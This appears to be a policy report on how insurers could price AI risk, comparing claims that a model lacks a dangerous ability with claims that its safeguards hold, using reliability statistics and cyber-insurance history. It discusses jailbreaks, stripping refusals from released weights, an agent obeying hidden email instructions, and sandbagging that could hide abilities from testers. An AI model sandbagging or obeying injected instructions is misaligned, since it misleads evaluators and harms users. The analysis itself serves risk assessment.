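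It can also be hard to tell whose safeguard is working. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) reports tests of biology assistants in which two systems built on Opus models seemed to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The model provider's layer accounted for a gain of 55.3 points. The controls added downstream contributed nothing in one system and made the other 4.3 points worse. A firm could sincerely credit its own filter for protection that came entirely from its supplier, and lose that protection by changing suppliers. The tests also did not establish that either system blocked less than 20 per cent of harmless requests, the study's limit. Customers will press a developer to loosen safeguards that block too many harmless requests.

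### The two claims side by side

| | Inability claim | Safeguard claim |
|---|---|---|
| What is most uncertain? | Whether testers brought out everything the model can do, and how long the result will hold | How much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, and how many people will make it |
| Does the risk grow with use? | Very little, if the claim is true | Yes, because more people make attempts and look for weaknesses |
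| Do failures leave a record? | Perhaps in general logs, but nobody is looking for them | Often, if the developer keeps logs, though a well-disguised attack can go unnoticed |
| How fast can the developer repair a failure? | Slowly, unless it withdraws the model, because it must retrain the model or build new safeguards | Sometimes within a day, but a universal jailbreak may take much longer |
| What if someone steals or publishes the weights? | The claim can still hold, if the tests allowed for further training | The claim fails for every copy outside the developer's control |
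| Does one failure expose every user? | Yes, wherever that version is in use | A universal jailbreak can; one customer's badly set permissions usually do not |

How much a model is used matters more for a claim about safeguards than for a claim that the model lacks an ability, partly because safeguards can fail in rare cases. In their 2024 work on safety cases, Clymer and colleagues warned that some inputs that cause failures may be too rare to appear in testing but common enough to occur after release. Users as a group may also put far more effort into jailbreaks than the testers did.

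Records help only if someone reads them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and says it used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. These are only the cases Anthropic caught, so an underwriter can't tell from them how many it missed. David C suggests logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including all model inputs, outputs and tool use. Attackers usually need several tries to refine an attack, and their failed attempts can warn the defender.

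The difference is clearest when outsiders have the model's weights. They can train away the refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and switch off the filters. AISI notes that the developer can't patch a copy it no longer hosts. A developer that publishes its weights can therefore offer an insurer little except an inability claim. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, a safeguard claim also depends on preventing theft. The example safety case simply assumes that no outsider is likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards.

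### Which claim should an insurer prefer?

An inability claim has the advantage of depending much less on what people do after the tests. The model does not become more capable because attackers are numerous and patient, or because the developer neglects its filters. A safeguard claim requires the developer to keep paying testers, fixing weaknesses and enforcing bans for the whole period of the insurance policy, and the developer may have commercial reasons to relax its safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's policy on what it would do if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, which could be a much lower standard than the one an insurer had priced.

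One advantage of a claim about safeguards is that developers can still make it about very capable models. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely first on inability, then on control measures, and later on evidence that models behave as intended. An underwriter can also learn more about the safeguards during the policy. If the time needed to defeat them falls from 40 hours to 5, the underwriter knows the risk has risen and can ask for repairs. With an inability claim, the underwriter may get no warning before a new test or a loss proves the claim wrong.

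Whether an underwriter should prefer safeguards or evidence of inability depends on how quickly the harm could happen and who holds the weights. If an attack takes hours, or anyone can download the model, the chance to repair safeguards helps little, and good evidence of inability is much more useful. If the model runs on the developer's servers and the harm takes months, closely watched safeguards may be a better risk than an inability test from last year.

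An underwriter can ask for both kinds of claim, but shouldn't treat them as independent. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the inability claim is wrong and a 10 per cent chance that the safeguards would fail. Multiplying these gives a 1 per cent chance of both, which is probably too low, because a developer that has overlooked an ability may not have built a filter for it or asked the red team to try it.

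## How much can clean tests and thin loss records prove?

An insurer with enough past claims can price a risk without fully understanding it. A motor insurer doesn't need to know why a particular driver will crash, because thousands of similar drivers had accidents at a steady rate last year. But an underwriter judging a claim that an AI model can't do something has only a short, untidy history of AI losses and tests in which the model failed to do it.

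### What actuaries need from the past

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $100,000 in a year. It expects 100 losses, and if the firms' losses are independent, the number will nearly always fall between 80 and 120. With only 100 firms, it expects one loss, but could easily see none or two. If a single fault can hit every firm at once, covering more firms no longer makes the yearly number of losses more predictable. The insurer of 10,000 firms might then see 99 years without a loss and one year with 10,000.

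If the 1 per cent comes from past claims, it is right only when the new customers resemble the old ones and the causes of loss haven't changed.

Firms use the same AI model for very different jobs, so their losses are hard to compare. They also depend on the same few models, so their losses are not independent. The risk changes quickly too. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, and they conclude that actuarial models will always lag behind the risk.

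Insurers can sometimes price a risk despite a thin loss record. The same authors point out that insurers priced nuclear power accurately by the 1970s with very few losses. But the authors estimate that the cycle of developing a technology, deploying it and learning from its use takes about 50 years for nuclear plants and 8 months for AI agents. Insurers will therefore learn about AI faster than they did about nuclear power, but what they learn will also go out of date sooner.

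In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. Five are actuarial: whether losses occur randomly, how large the biggest could be, how large they are on average, how often they happen, and how much the customer knows that the insurer doesn't. The others concern affordable premiums, adequate limits, public policy and the law. The Geneva Association (2025) applied all nine to businesses' use of generative AI and rated three, all of them actuarial, as violations of traditional insurability.

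CSIS gives two different lists of the three failures. Its key judgments name maximum possible loss, loss frequency and information asymmetry, but its detailed discussion replaces loss frequency with average loss amount. The detailed discussion is right, because the Association's report, *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), singles out maximum loss, average loss and information asymmetry in its summary. The difference matters because time would solve a shortage of losses, and the Association expects enough of them in the medium term. Time alone won't make the largest losses smaller or show an insurer what its customers know.

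The Association calls its ratings inherently subjective, and the evidence behind them is uneven. To show that AI has no stable average loss, CSIS lists Air Canada's loss of 812 Canadian dollars, a $25 million deepfake fraud against the engineering firm Arup, a $110 million defamation claim against Google and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. It attributes all four to systems that confidently generate false content. But a deepfake is a tool for fraud, the copyright dispute was about training data, and nobody has paid the amount sought in the defamation claim. An actuary would put these cases in four separate categories, each with almost no loss data.

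A believable claim that a model cannot do something would help with two of the three failures, because it would rule out some of the largest losses and give the insurer information it could not otherwise get. The insurer would first need a way to judge whether such a claim is believable.

### Counting incidents

Road safety researchers count deaths per mile driven. Trout and colleagues tried to build a similar rate for AI by dividing an index of incidents by an index of usage, with both set to 1 in 2023. The incident index averages four series: reports in the public AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and the misuse figures that OpenAI and Anthropic each publish, such as the number of accounts banned. The usage index combines user numbers for ChatGPT and Gemini, messages sent to ChatGPT, tokens processed, and, with double weight, business spending on access to models.

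By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80 per cent. Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio 45 times, leaving out one or two of the series each time, and it fell in all but one case. That case relied entirely on the two companies' own figures, which are missing for much of 2023.

That is encouraging, but the paper cautions against relying on it, because it rests on three annual data points that mix actual harm with allegations in lawsuits and misuse that a company stopped. The paper also suggests that people may be reporting a shrinking share of incidents as AI becomes routine, which would make the ratio fall even if the technology got no safer. Other biases raise the ratio, because a company that spends more on detection finds more misuse. The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement.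 Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by 12.5 per cent.

Even taken at face value, the index shows total incidents nearly quadrupling in two years, because use grew much faster than safety improved. The index also doesn't measure the size of losses, so it would count an invented refund policy and a crippled hospital as one incident each. Trout and colleagues see signs that the worst losses are getting larger.

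The index is least useful for inability claims, because a lack of incidents can mean either that the model lacks a dangerous ability or that it has one nobody has discovered yet.

### What 300 failures are worth

Tests can generate data much faster than losses do. Suppose a model has some unknown chance *p* of completing a dangerous task on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5 per cent:

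> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

> p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate after 300 clean trials is about 1 per cent. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about 3 million clean trials.

In the earlier sample claim, a model failed all 50 attempts to take over a test network, which supports an upper bound of about 6 per cent on its true success rate. At that rate, an attacker would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding within 12 attempts. The claim allowed $500 of computing per attempt, so 300 attempts would cost $150,000 and 3 million would cost $1.5 billion.

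The bound is a pessimistic figure, and the true rate may well be zero. If the rate were above the bound, a clean run would happen less than one time in 20, which is not the same as a 95 per cent probability that the rate is lower. If 20 developers each ran 300 trials on models that succeed 1 per cent of the time, on average one would get a clean run by luck, and that developer would have the best reason to show its results to an insurer. A developer could also get a clean run by repeating its tests until one occurred, so the underwriter should ask to see every run.

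The trials are also rarely independent, because testers tend to run a few tasks many times each. If a model either can or can't do a given task, so that all 30 attempts at it go the same way, then 300 attempts at ten tasks amount to ten trials, and the bound rises from 1 per cent to 26 per cent. Failures on different tasks can also share a cause. For example, a single improvement in scaffolding might have fixed many of gpt-oss's failures on simulated networks.

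The test tasks are not a random sample of what attackers will try, because testers pick tasks that they can build, score and run safely. The maker of ordinary software can record how customers use a product and test it in the same proportions. This method doesn't work for attackers, who look for whatever the testers left out. Even extensive data on last year's attacks can't make the tests a fair sample of next year's.

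### An older problem in software

Engineers ran into these limits when computers began to control aircraft. Some aircraft equipment had to average less than one failure in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded that the methods then available could not show that complex software was that reliable.

Part of their argument concerns a program that has run for *t₀* hours without failing, and an observer who began with no opinion about its reliability. The probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is:

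> t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance that the program will fail within the next 1,000. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion more clean hours must first watch a billion, or about 114,000 years. Prior confidence in the program can shorten the wait, but only if it accounts for nearly all of the final confidence. In one example, an observer who will test for 1,000 hours and wants a median time to failure of a million hours has to believe essentially from the start that the median is a million.

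By the same arithmetic, AI tests are weak evidence of what will happen in use, because users make far more attempts than testers do. If attempts are treated like hours, a model that has failed at a task in all 300 test attempts has only about a 1 per cent chance of failing in all of the next 30,000. Littlewood and Strigini also point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, so engineers can regain their confidence only by watching the repaired program run for a long time. Likewise, a developer that retrains a model after testing it can regain confidence only by testing the retrained model at length.

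In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their earlier paper and rejected the common reading that it had set a fixed numerical limit. Faster computers had since made very long tests practical. But they argued that as the number of trials grows, the doubt shifts to whether the test equipment works and scores the results correctly. The setup error in AISI's Zero Energy test happened to help a model, but an error that broke a model's tools could produce thousands of failures that prove nothing about the model's abilities.

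They also wrote that they would now pay more attention to the difference between showing that a program rarely fails and showing that it has no faults. The formula above covers only rare failure, because it assumes that the program will eventually fail. An inability claim is like a claim of no faults, because it means that the success rate is exactly zero.

### Treating inability as a yes-or-no question

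If a claim specifies the attacker, the tools and the budget, it is either true or false. An underwriter can then estimate the probability that the ability exists even though the tests didn't find it. Let *q* be the probability before testing, and *d* the probability that the tests would reveal the ability if it were there. Assume there are no false alarms, which is reasonable because a model that completes the task has shown that it can. After a clean result, the probability that the model has the ability is:

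> q(1 − d) / [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)]

Suppose *q* is 10 per cent and *d* is 80 per cent. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have the ability and the tests catch 80 of them. The other 20 pass, along with the 900 that lack the ability. So 20 of the 920 models that pass have the ability, or about 2.2 per cent. If the tests catch 95 per cent, the figure is 5 out of 905, or about 0.55 per cent.

This is a much better result than the rule of three seemed to allow, but it depends on the starting probability and the detection rate, and nobody knows either well. If half of the models had the ability to begin with, a clean result on the 80 per cent test would still leave a probability of about 17 per cent that the model has it. The starting probability should usually rise with each generation of models, so the same test result becomes less reassuring over time. A developer can't work out the detection rate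 from the number of trials, because 10,000 attempts with poor prompts may reveal less than ten attempts after fine-tuning. A developer could estimate it by training the ability into a copy of the model, hiding it, and seeing whether testers find it, though this would only measure how well they find abilities hidden in that way.

Repeating the tests helps only if the next round could catch what the last one missed. The table uses the same 10 and 80 per cent and gives the probability, after several clean rounds, that the model has the ability.

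| Clean rounds | All misses are chance | Half the misses share a cause | All misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 0.44% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 0.09% | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| 10 | Almost zero | 1.1% | 2.2% |

A shared cause might be sandbagging or an attack method that only a government knows. In the middle case, a third round of testing adds very little, and the next seven add almost nothing.

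Hiring a second group of testers may help less than it seems. Software engineers once hoped that versions of a program written by separate teams would fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which using several versions improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everybody, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. Likewise, abilities that one testing firm finds hard to bring out of a model are probably hard for other firms too. If the first firm has only tried prompts, a second firm that fine-tunes the model would add more than one that repeats the prompts.

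A 2.2 per cent probability that the ability exists is also very different from a 2.2 per cent success rate. With a success rate, losses would arrive at a fairly steady pace and the insurer could adjust. With a 2.2 per cent probability that the ability exists, the insurer will probably see no losses of this kind, but there is a small chance that attackers can cause them repeatedly.

### When part of a system might be perfect

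The probability that something has no faults can be combined with an ordinary failure rate. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) considers a safety system with two channels, either of which can keep the system safe. Channel A is complex and presumably has faults, while channel B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may have none.

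An accident requires both channels to fail on the same occasion. With two complex channels, nobody can simply multiply the failure rates, because the occasions that defeat one are likely to defeat the other. But B can fail only if it has a fault in the first place. Even if a faulty B fails every time A does, the probability that the system fails on a given occasion is at most:

> P(A fails on that occasion) × P(B has a fault)

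The case for B being perfect depends on its extreme simplicity and extensive analysis, and a model with billions of weights has neither. Nobody can read through the weights and confirm that an ability is missing, so the only evidence for the claim is that attempts to find the ability have failed. An underwriter therefore can't justify treating a developer's safeguards as A and the model's inability as B, then multiplying the chance that a jailbreak works by the 2.2 per cent.

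The multiplication also treats both probabilities as known, but an assessor is unsure of them. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues point out in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* that an assessor's beliefs about the two channels are not independent. If an underwriter learns that a developer tested carelessly for an ability, the developer's jailbreak tests deserve less trust too.

The result fits some safeguards much better than it fits inability. Suppose a hospital's agent reads email from strangers, and a short piece of code blocks its access to patient records while it does so. The model is the complex channel and the code is the simple one. To use invented figures, if the model obeys a hidden instruction in one email out of 200, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the code has a flaw, the probability that a given email leads to a leak is at most one in 20,000. The 1 per cent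 might deserve some confidence because someone can inspect the code line by line. But the one in 20,000 is an average over two very different situations. Most likely the code works and no email causes a leak, but if it has a flaw, one email in every 200 could.

### Years without a claim

A developer may point out that it has released many models and that none has led to a claim. Littlewood and Strigini examined a similar argument, that a method which has always produced reliable software will do so again. If the method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the observer began with no opinion about it, the probability that it will succeed next time is:

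> (n + 1) / (n + 2)

After five harmless models, the probability that the sixth is harmless would be 6/7, leaving a one in seven chance of harm. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this was probably optimistic, because it assumes that the new product is like the old ones, and nobody had a convincing way to measure how similar software products were. The assumption is weaker still for AI, since developers release new models largely because they can do things the old ones couldn't. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on AISI's hardest network did not predict how GPT-6 Astra would perform there.

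A lack of claims is also weak evidence about the old models. Before an insurer records a claim, someone must discover the ability and use it to cause harm. The victim must then trace the harm to the model and have a policy that covers it, and the insurer must notice that AI was involved. Under silent cover, insurers often don't notice. A model may also have no claims because its safeguards worked, or because few people had access to it, as with Claude Mythos Preview at first.

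The earlier formula shows that a year without claims is weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Suppose again that 100 models out of 1,000 have the ability, but that only 5 per cent of those would lead to a recorded claim within a year. After a year, 95 of the 995 models without claims have the ability, so the probability has fallen only from 10 per cent to about 9.5 per cent. Ten years without claims, longer than most models are likely to stay on sale, would lower it to about 6.2 per cent, still nearly three times the figure after one clean round of the 80 per cent test.

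## What happened when cyber insurers priced security controls?

Cyber insurers faced a similar problem two decades ago. They had few past losses to work from, the technology kept changing, and applicants knew far more about their own systems than underwriters did. *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) traces the business back to 2002, when California became the first American state to make companies report breaches of personal data. Victims learned of the breaches and sued, and companies bought insurance against the legal costs. To tell safer applicants from riskier ones, insurers asked about security controls, the measures a company takes to keep attackers out or limit the damage they do.

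One such control is multi-factor authentication. It requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a thief who has only the password can't get in. A company that relies on it is making a kind of safeguard claim, because the attack is still possible but the control makes it harder.

### From a question to a condition of cover

Insurers in the regulated part of the American market must publicly file their application forms and prices with state authorities. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) studied 235 sets of filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California from 2007 to 2017. The filings contained 34 different questionnaires, which together covered 118 topics. The median questionnaire had 26 questions and the longest had almost 70. Two-factor authentication came up less often than firewalls, antivirus software or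 encryption. Insurers often asked whether an applicant had a written security policy but not what it contained, and only one asked how much the applicant spent on security.

Cyber insurers now routinely offer discounts of up to 25 per cent for excellent security, including multi-factor authentication, according to Trout and colleagues. Many insurers refuse to sell cover without multi-factor authentication. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) takes this as evidence that insurers can find protections that last. A company can also lose its cover if it gives a wrong answer about its security. In 2022 Travelers went to court to cancel a policy it had sold to International Control Services, alleging that the company had misdescribed its use of multi-factor authentication.

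An insurer that takes 10 per cent off the premium for a security control needs some idea of how much the control reduces losses. It can know less if it makes the control a condition of cover, because it only has to believe that the control is worth having.

### What the filed prices rewarded

In 56 of the filings, insurers explained to regulators how they had set their prices. Some took figures from surveys, and others copied competitors or adapted prices from other kinds of insurance. One insurer estimated the trend in cyber losses from ten years of fiduciary liability claims, which concern the mismanagement of other people's money, because that insurance had similar limits. Another admitted that it had received no claims in three years.

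Romanosky and colleagues found 69 distinct rate schedules, the formulas and tables that turn an application into a price. Nineteen used a flat rate, with at most a rough adjustment for the type of hazard. In one flat-rate calculation from the researchers' slides, the insurer put the chance of a computer attack at 0.2 per cent and its cost at $49,800. That gives an expected loss of $99.60, and the insurer charged $153, keeping 35 per cent of the premium as a profit load.

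The other 50 schedules began with a base rate and multiplied it by a series of factors, and 39 of those 50 included questions about security. In simplified form:

> Premium = base rate × limit factor × industry factor × security factors × claims history factor

The slides also show how far some of these items could move a price:

| What the insurer considered | Lowest | Highest | Highest divided by lowest |
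|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's assets, from $100 million or less up to $100 billion (sets the base rate) | $5,000 | $45,000 | 9 |
| Limit, from $1 million to $25 million | 1.000 | 8.925 | 8.9 |
| Industry | 0.85 | 1.20 | 1.4 |
| Written security policy | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.5 |

Combining these examples, which may come from different insurers, shows how the arithmetic works. A hospital group with $200 million of assets starts at $7,000. Multiplying by 2.987 for a $5 million limit and by 1.20 for health care brings the price to about $25,100. The group then says whether it has an information security policy and whether it keeps the policy current and reviews it every year. Answering yes to both could lower the price to about $20,100, and answering no to both could raise it to about $30,100.

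A company's size had the largest effect on its premium, but its answers about security could matter as much as its industry. Those answers measured little of an applicant's actual security, since the hospital group could get its reduction with a document that nobody followed.

*The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution* (Woods, Moore and Simpson, 2019) collected 26 pricing schemes from California. These also let underwriters choose many of the adjustments for an applicant's characteristics, often multiplying the price by anything from 0.75 to 1.25. Revenue again had a much larger effect, and some insurers charged large companies 100 times as much as small ones.

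The researchers then used the prices to estimate the losses that insurers seemed to expect. For a retailer with $50 million of revenue, one insurer's prices implied an expected loss of about $76,000 a year and another's about $6.3 million. Neither figure is reliable, because the method has to extrapolate to losses above the policies' limits, but the insurers seem to have disagreed widely about the worst losses. A 10 per cent adjustment for good security doesn't make such a rough estimate much more accurate.

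### The ransomware years

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In the California filings, which run up to 2018, fifteen of the insurers priced ransomware cover separately. They charged an average of 15 per cent of the price of basic cyber liability cover.

A sharp rise in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), a second article by Schwarcz and Wolff, reports that insurers doubled or tripled premiums for many customers. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Cyber Risk Toolkit* (2023) reports that American cyber insurance premiums totaled $4.6 billion in 2021, more than double the 2019 figure. That total excludes surplus lines, a more lightly regulated part of the market.

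The discounts for security were small compared with the repricing. Suppose a company with excellent controls had earned the full 25 per cent off a $20,000 premium and paid $15,000. If its insurer then tripled all prices because it had misjudged the general level of risk, the company would pay $45,000. That $30,000 increase would be six times the $5,000 its controls had saved it.

Insurers might have limited the damage by requiring multi-factor authentication sooner. Trout and colleagues blame competition for the delay. When cover is cheap and insurers are competing for customers, an underwriter who demands a new control may lose the sale to one who doesn't. Trout and colleagues argue that reinsurers, who take on about half of cyber premiums, should have pressed for minimum standards. It is hard to know whether earlier standards would have reduced the surge, since attackers adapt too.

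### From annual forms to continuous scans

An insurer that relies on a questionnaire checks a company's security only once a year, and even an honest answer can mislead. Schwarcz and Wolff give the example of a company that uses multi-factor authentication but forgets to turn it on for some old accounts. The company can truthfully say that it uses multi-factor authentication, even though an attacker could get into one of those accounts with a stolen password.

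Insurers have therefore begun to check companies' security themselves. Automated scans take minutes and examine the parts of a company's network visible from the internet, much as an attacker would. For example, a scan can find a computer that accepts remote connections from anyone. In *Cyber insurance pricing shouldn’t be a secret*, Coalition calls this kind of remote access one of the biggest risks and says the severity of the resulting incidents rose by 103 per cent in 2021. Some insurers keep scanning after selling a policy and warn the customer when a new weakness appears.

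An outside scan can't show whether a company's backups work or which employees have too much access. Cloud providers can see more of a customer's settings, and some insurers have agreements with them to get that information. In their history of the market, Woods and Wolff (2024) treat these partnerships as a separate product, alongside warranties and ordinary insurance.

Accounts differ on how far the market has changed. Trout says that insurers now scan continuously. Schwarcz and Wolff say that many still rely on questionnaires, because brokers and customers want a quick, unobtrusive assessment and will go elsewhere if they don't get one. CSIS concludes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed the infrastructure to verify what customers say. These accounts could be true of different insurers. Scanning also suits small companies better, while large ones with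 complicated networks still need people to assess them.

### Which controls go with fewer incidents?

By 2023 insurers had been asking about controls for years, but little published evidence showed which ones worked. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* tried to provide some by matching the company's cyber claims records with organisations' answers to a security questionnaire. Marsh's *Using cybersecurity analytics to prioritize cybersecurity investments* describes the sample only as "hundreds of responses".

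Automated hardening, in which software applies standard secure settings to servers and operating systems, had by far the largest effect of any control in Marsh McLennan's (2023) study. Organisations that used it were nearly six times less likely to have an incident than those that did not.

It is tempting to read this as the effect of installing the software, but careful companies tend to adopt many controls together. Suppose that 500 careful companies each have a 2 per cent chance of an incident and 500 careless ones have a 10 per cent chance. A certain control does nothing at all, but 400 of the careful companies have it and only 100 of the careless ones do:

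| | Careful companies | Careless companies | Expected incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the control | 400 | 100 | 8 + 10 = 18 | 3.6% |
| Without the control | 100 | 400 | 2 + 40 = 42 | 8.4% |

Companies with the useless control have fewer than half as many incidents as those without it. Carefulness alone could produce a sixfold difference only if careful companies were at least six times safer than careless ones. That gap is large, so hardening probably does help, but its true effect could be well below sixfold. A sample of hundreds may also contain few incidents, which would make the estimate unstable. Bias can make controls look less effective than they are, because a company that has just been attacked often buys new controls and then reports having them.

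Marsh McLennan has an interest in whether the controls work, because it arranges cyber insurance. Tom Reagan, who led its cyber practice in the United States and Canada, told Computer Weekly that underwriters already commonly required all the key controls in the study. As a broker, Marsh McLennan has to persuade customers to adopt those controls, and evidence that they work helps it do so.

Marsh McLennan has also analysed data from Bitsight, a company that rates other companies' security from the outside. Bitsight's *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics* reports that 14 of Bitsight's measures correlated with incidents across thousands of organisations. This sample is larger and doesn't rely on companies' own accounts of their security. Careful companies would still look better on many measures, so the correlations don't show which measures prevent incidents. Bitsight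 also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the data.

Insurers could learn more about which controls work from information they already hold. Romanosky (2022), in *The State of Cybersecurity and Opportunities for Cyber Insurance*, told a US government advisory council that insurers didn't know which controls reduced risk most, and proposed combining customers' applications with their later claims. An insurer that introduced a requirement in January could go further and compare customers who renewed that month with those who had renewed the previous December. The December group would adopt the control almost a year later, for reasons unrelated to how careful they were.

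Records of past attacks may not be good enough for pricing security controls. Schwarcz and Wolff report that the lawyers whom insurers supply after an attack sometimes don't want anyone to record which controls were in place, because people harmed by the attack could use that information in court.

### Did insurance make anyone safer?

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would identify the best security practices and reward companies for following them, as fire insurers had done with sprinklers. Schwarcz and Wolff think this failed. They argue that most insurers ended up basing premiums on revenue and industry because assessing security was too difficult, so companies learned that better security would not lower their premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same with AI and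 want governments to require audits, tests and incident reports instead of relying on insurers.

The filed rate schedules complicate this account, since more than half of them included security questions. But Schwarcz and Wolff seem right that the incentive was weak. Average premiums were between $10,000 and $25,000 when Romanosky and colleagues wrote in 2019. At those prices, a 25 per cent discount would have saved a company between $2,500 and $6,250 a year, which wouldn't have paid for much security.

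Trout replies that insurers can do some good without accurate prices. They can refuse to cover companies that lack basic controls, and many require multi-factor authentication. Even a crude premium rises as a company grows or uses a technology more, which gives the company a reason to limit risky activity. Trout completed the underlying research before joining AIUC, which did not fund it.

The point about requirements is persuasive. The point about crude premiums helps less with claims about what an AI model can do. A premium based on how much people use a model might discourage a developer from deploying it widely, but it gives the developer no reason to find out whether the model is dangerous, because a developer that tested thoroughly would pay the same as one that didn't.

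In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) counts insurance as successful regulation only if insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages. Cyber insurance may also increase harm by drawing criminals to victims whose insurers will pay the ransom. Showing that insurance reduced harm overall would require a good estimate of what would have happened without it.

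Trout and colleagues infer from loss ratios that better underwriting and help with security led to fewer and smaller claims. A loss ratio is what an insurer pays in claims, here including the cost of legal defence, divided by what it collects in premiums. Among the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups, the average loss ratio of the five highest was 53 percentage points above that of the five lowest in 2019, and 74 points above it in 2020, as ransomware spread.

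But ranking insurers by their results creates a gap even if they are all equally skilled. If the loss ratios of 20 identical insurers differed only by luck, with a standard deviation of 22 points, the five lowest would average about 53 points below the five highest. The wider gap in 2020 could also have arisen without a difference in skill. If every insurer's claims had risen by 40 per cent while premiums stayed the same, every loss ratio would have been 1.4 times as high, and a gap of 53 points would have grown to 74.

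The chart's labels also don't specify whether the best quarter of insurers had the same members each year. If Trout and colleagues ranked the insurers afresh each year, there would always be a best quarter, even if its members kept changing. A fairer test would follow the insurers with the lowest loss ratios in 2018 through the ransomware years. Another would compare insurers that scanned their customers with insurers that relied on forms. Trout and colleagues mention two specialists with low loss ratios, Corvus and Beazley, which help customers improve their security. Those examples fit the argument, but a low ratio can also come from high prices or narrow cover.

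A survey of German businesses that they cite is more useful because it measures losses directly. Over four years, cyber losses rose by about 70 per cent among insured companies and by 250 per cent in the economy as a whole. Insurers may have helped, or they may have picked companies whose security was already improving. On this evidence, insurers probably helped to spread a few basic controls, but there is little to suggest that they could tell what each one was worth.

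### What an AI insurer can borrow

Cyber insurers' methods suit claims about AI safeguards fairly well. An underwriter can check whether a filter is on or whether an agent has access to a payment system, just as a cloud provider can report whether a customer has turned on multi-factor authentication. Trout and colleagues suggest that model providers could tell insurers which version of a model a customer uses, whether its content filter is on, and how often the provider blocks its requests. As safeguards fail at some companies and hold at others, insurers will gradually learn from insurance claims which safeguards are worth paying for. Like cyber insurers, though, they will have trouble telling whether a safeguard reduced losses or whether the companies that use it are more careful in general.

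A claim that an AI model can't do something is loosely like a company's claim that it holds no sensitive data. Cyber insurers ask applicants what sensitive data they hold, because a company that stores no credit card numbers can't lose any, and some insurers adjusted their prices for the kind of data a company held. But an underwriter can't search a model's weights the way an auditor can search a company's databases for a forgotten file of card numbers.

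Insurers also have less chance to learn from mistakes about what an AI model can't do. Cyber insurers badly underestimated ransomware, but they soon learned this from claims and could raise prices and demand new controls at the next renewal. An insurer that gives a discount because it wrongly believes a model can't do something may get no such warning until someone uses that ability.

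## How could each kind of claim become a premium?

Many cyber insurers multiplied a base price by a series of factors, and Trout and colleagues propose something similar for AI agents. Their formula is a sketch, with no values attached to its terms:

> Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specifications × sector × accumulation loading) / (1 − profit margin)

Four of the paper's 37 authors work for AIUC, which sells AI insurance and certification and would benefit if insurers gave discounts for certified safeguards.

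The first three terms give the expected loss. Severity is the cost of an incident, which underwriters can often estimate from incidents that didn't involve AI. Red teaming gives an idea of the worst case. Probability is the chance of an incident per unit of use. Until there are enough insurance claims to measure it, Trout and colleagues would rely on tests that simulate a system's ordinary work. Exposure is the amount of use. Insurers usually approximate it by a company's revenue or size, but the model provider's count of requests would be more accurate.

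The other terms adjust that figure. The system specifications term covers features such as safeguards, and the sector term makes an agent in finance more expensive to insure than the same agent in a warehouse. The accumulation loading accounts for the risk that one cause leads to losses for many customers.

Suppose an agent handles 2 million tasks a year, one task in a million goes wrong, and each failure costs $100,000. The expected loss is $200,000. With invented factors of 0.8 for good safeguards, 1.3 for finance and 1.1 for accumulation, and a 10 per cent profit margin, the premium is about $254,000. Without the discount for safeguards, it would be about $318,000.

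An underwriter using this formula can count a safeguard claim twice. Trout and colleagues want underwriters to reward safeguards through the system specifications term, but testers may already have measured the probability of failure with the safeguards switched on. If a filter halved failures in the tests, a further 20 per cent discount for having it would reward the filter twice. An underwriter should either test without the filter and give the discount, or test with it and give none.

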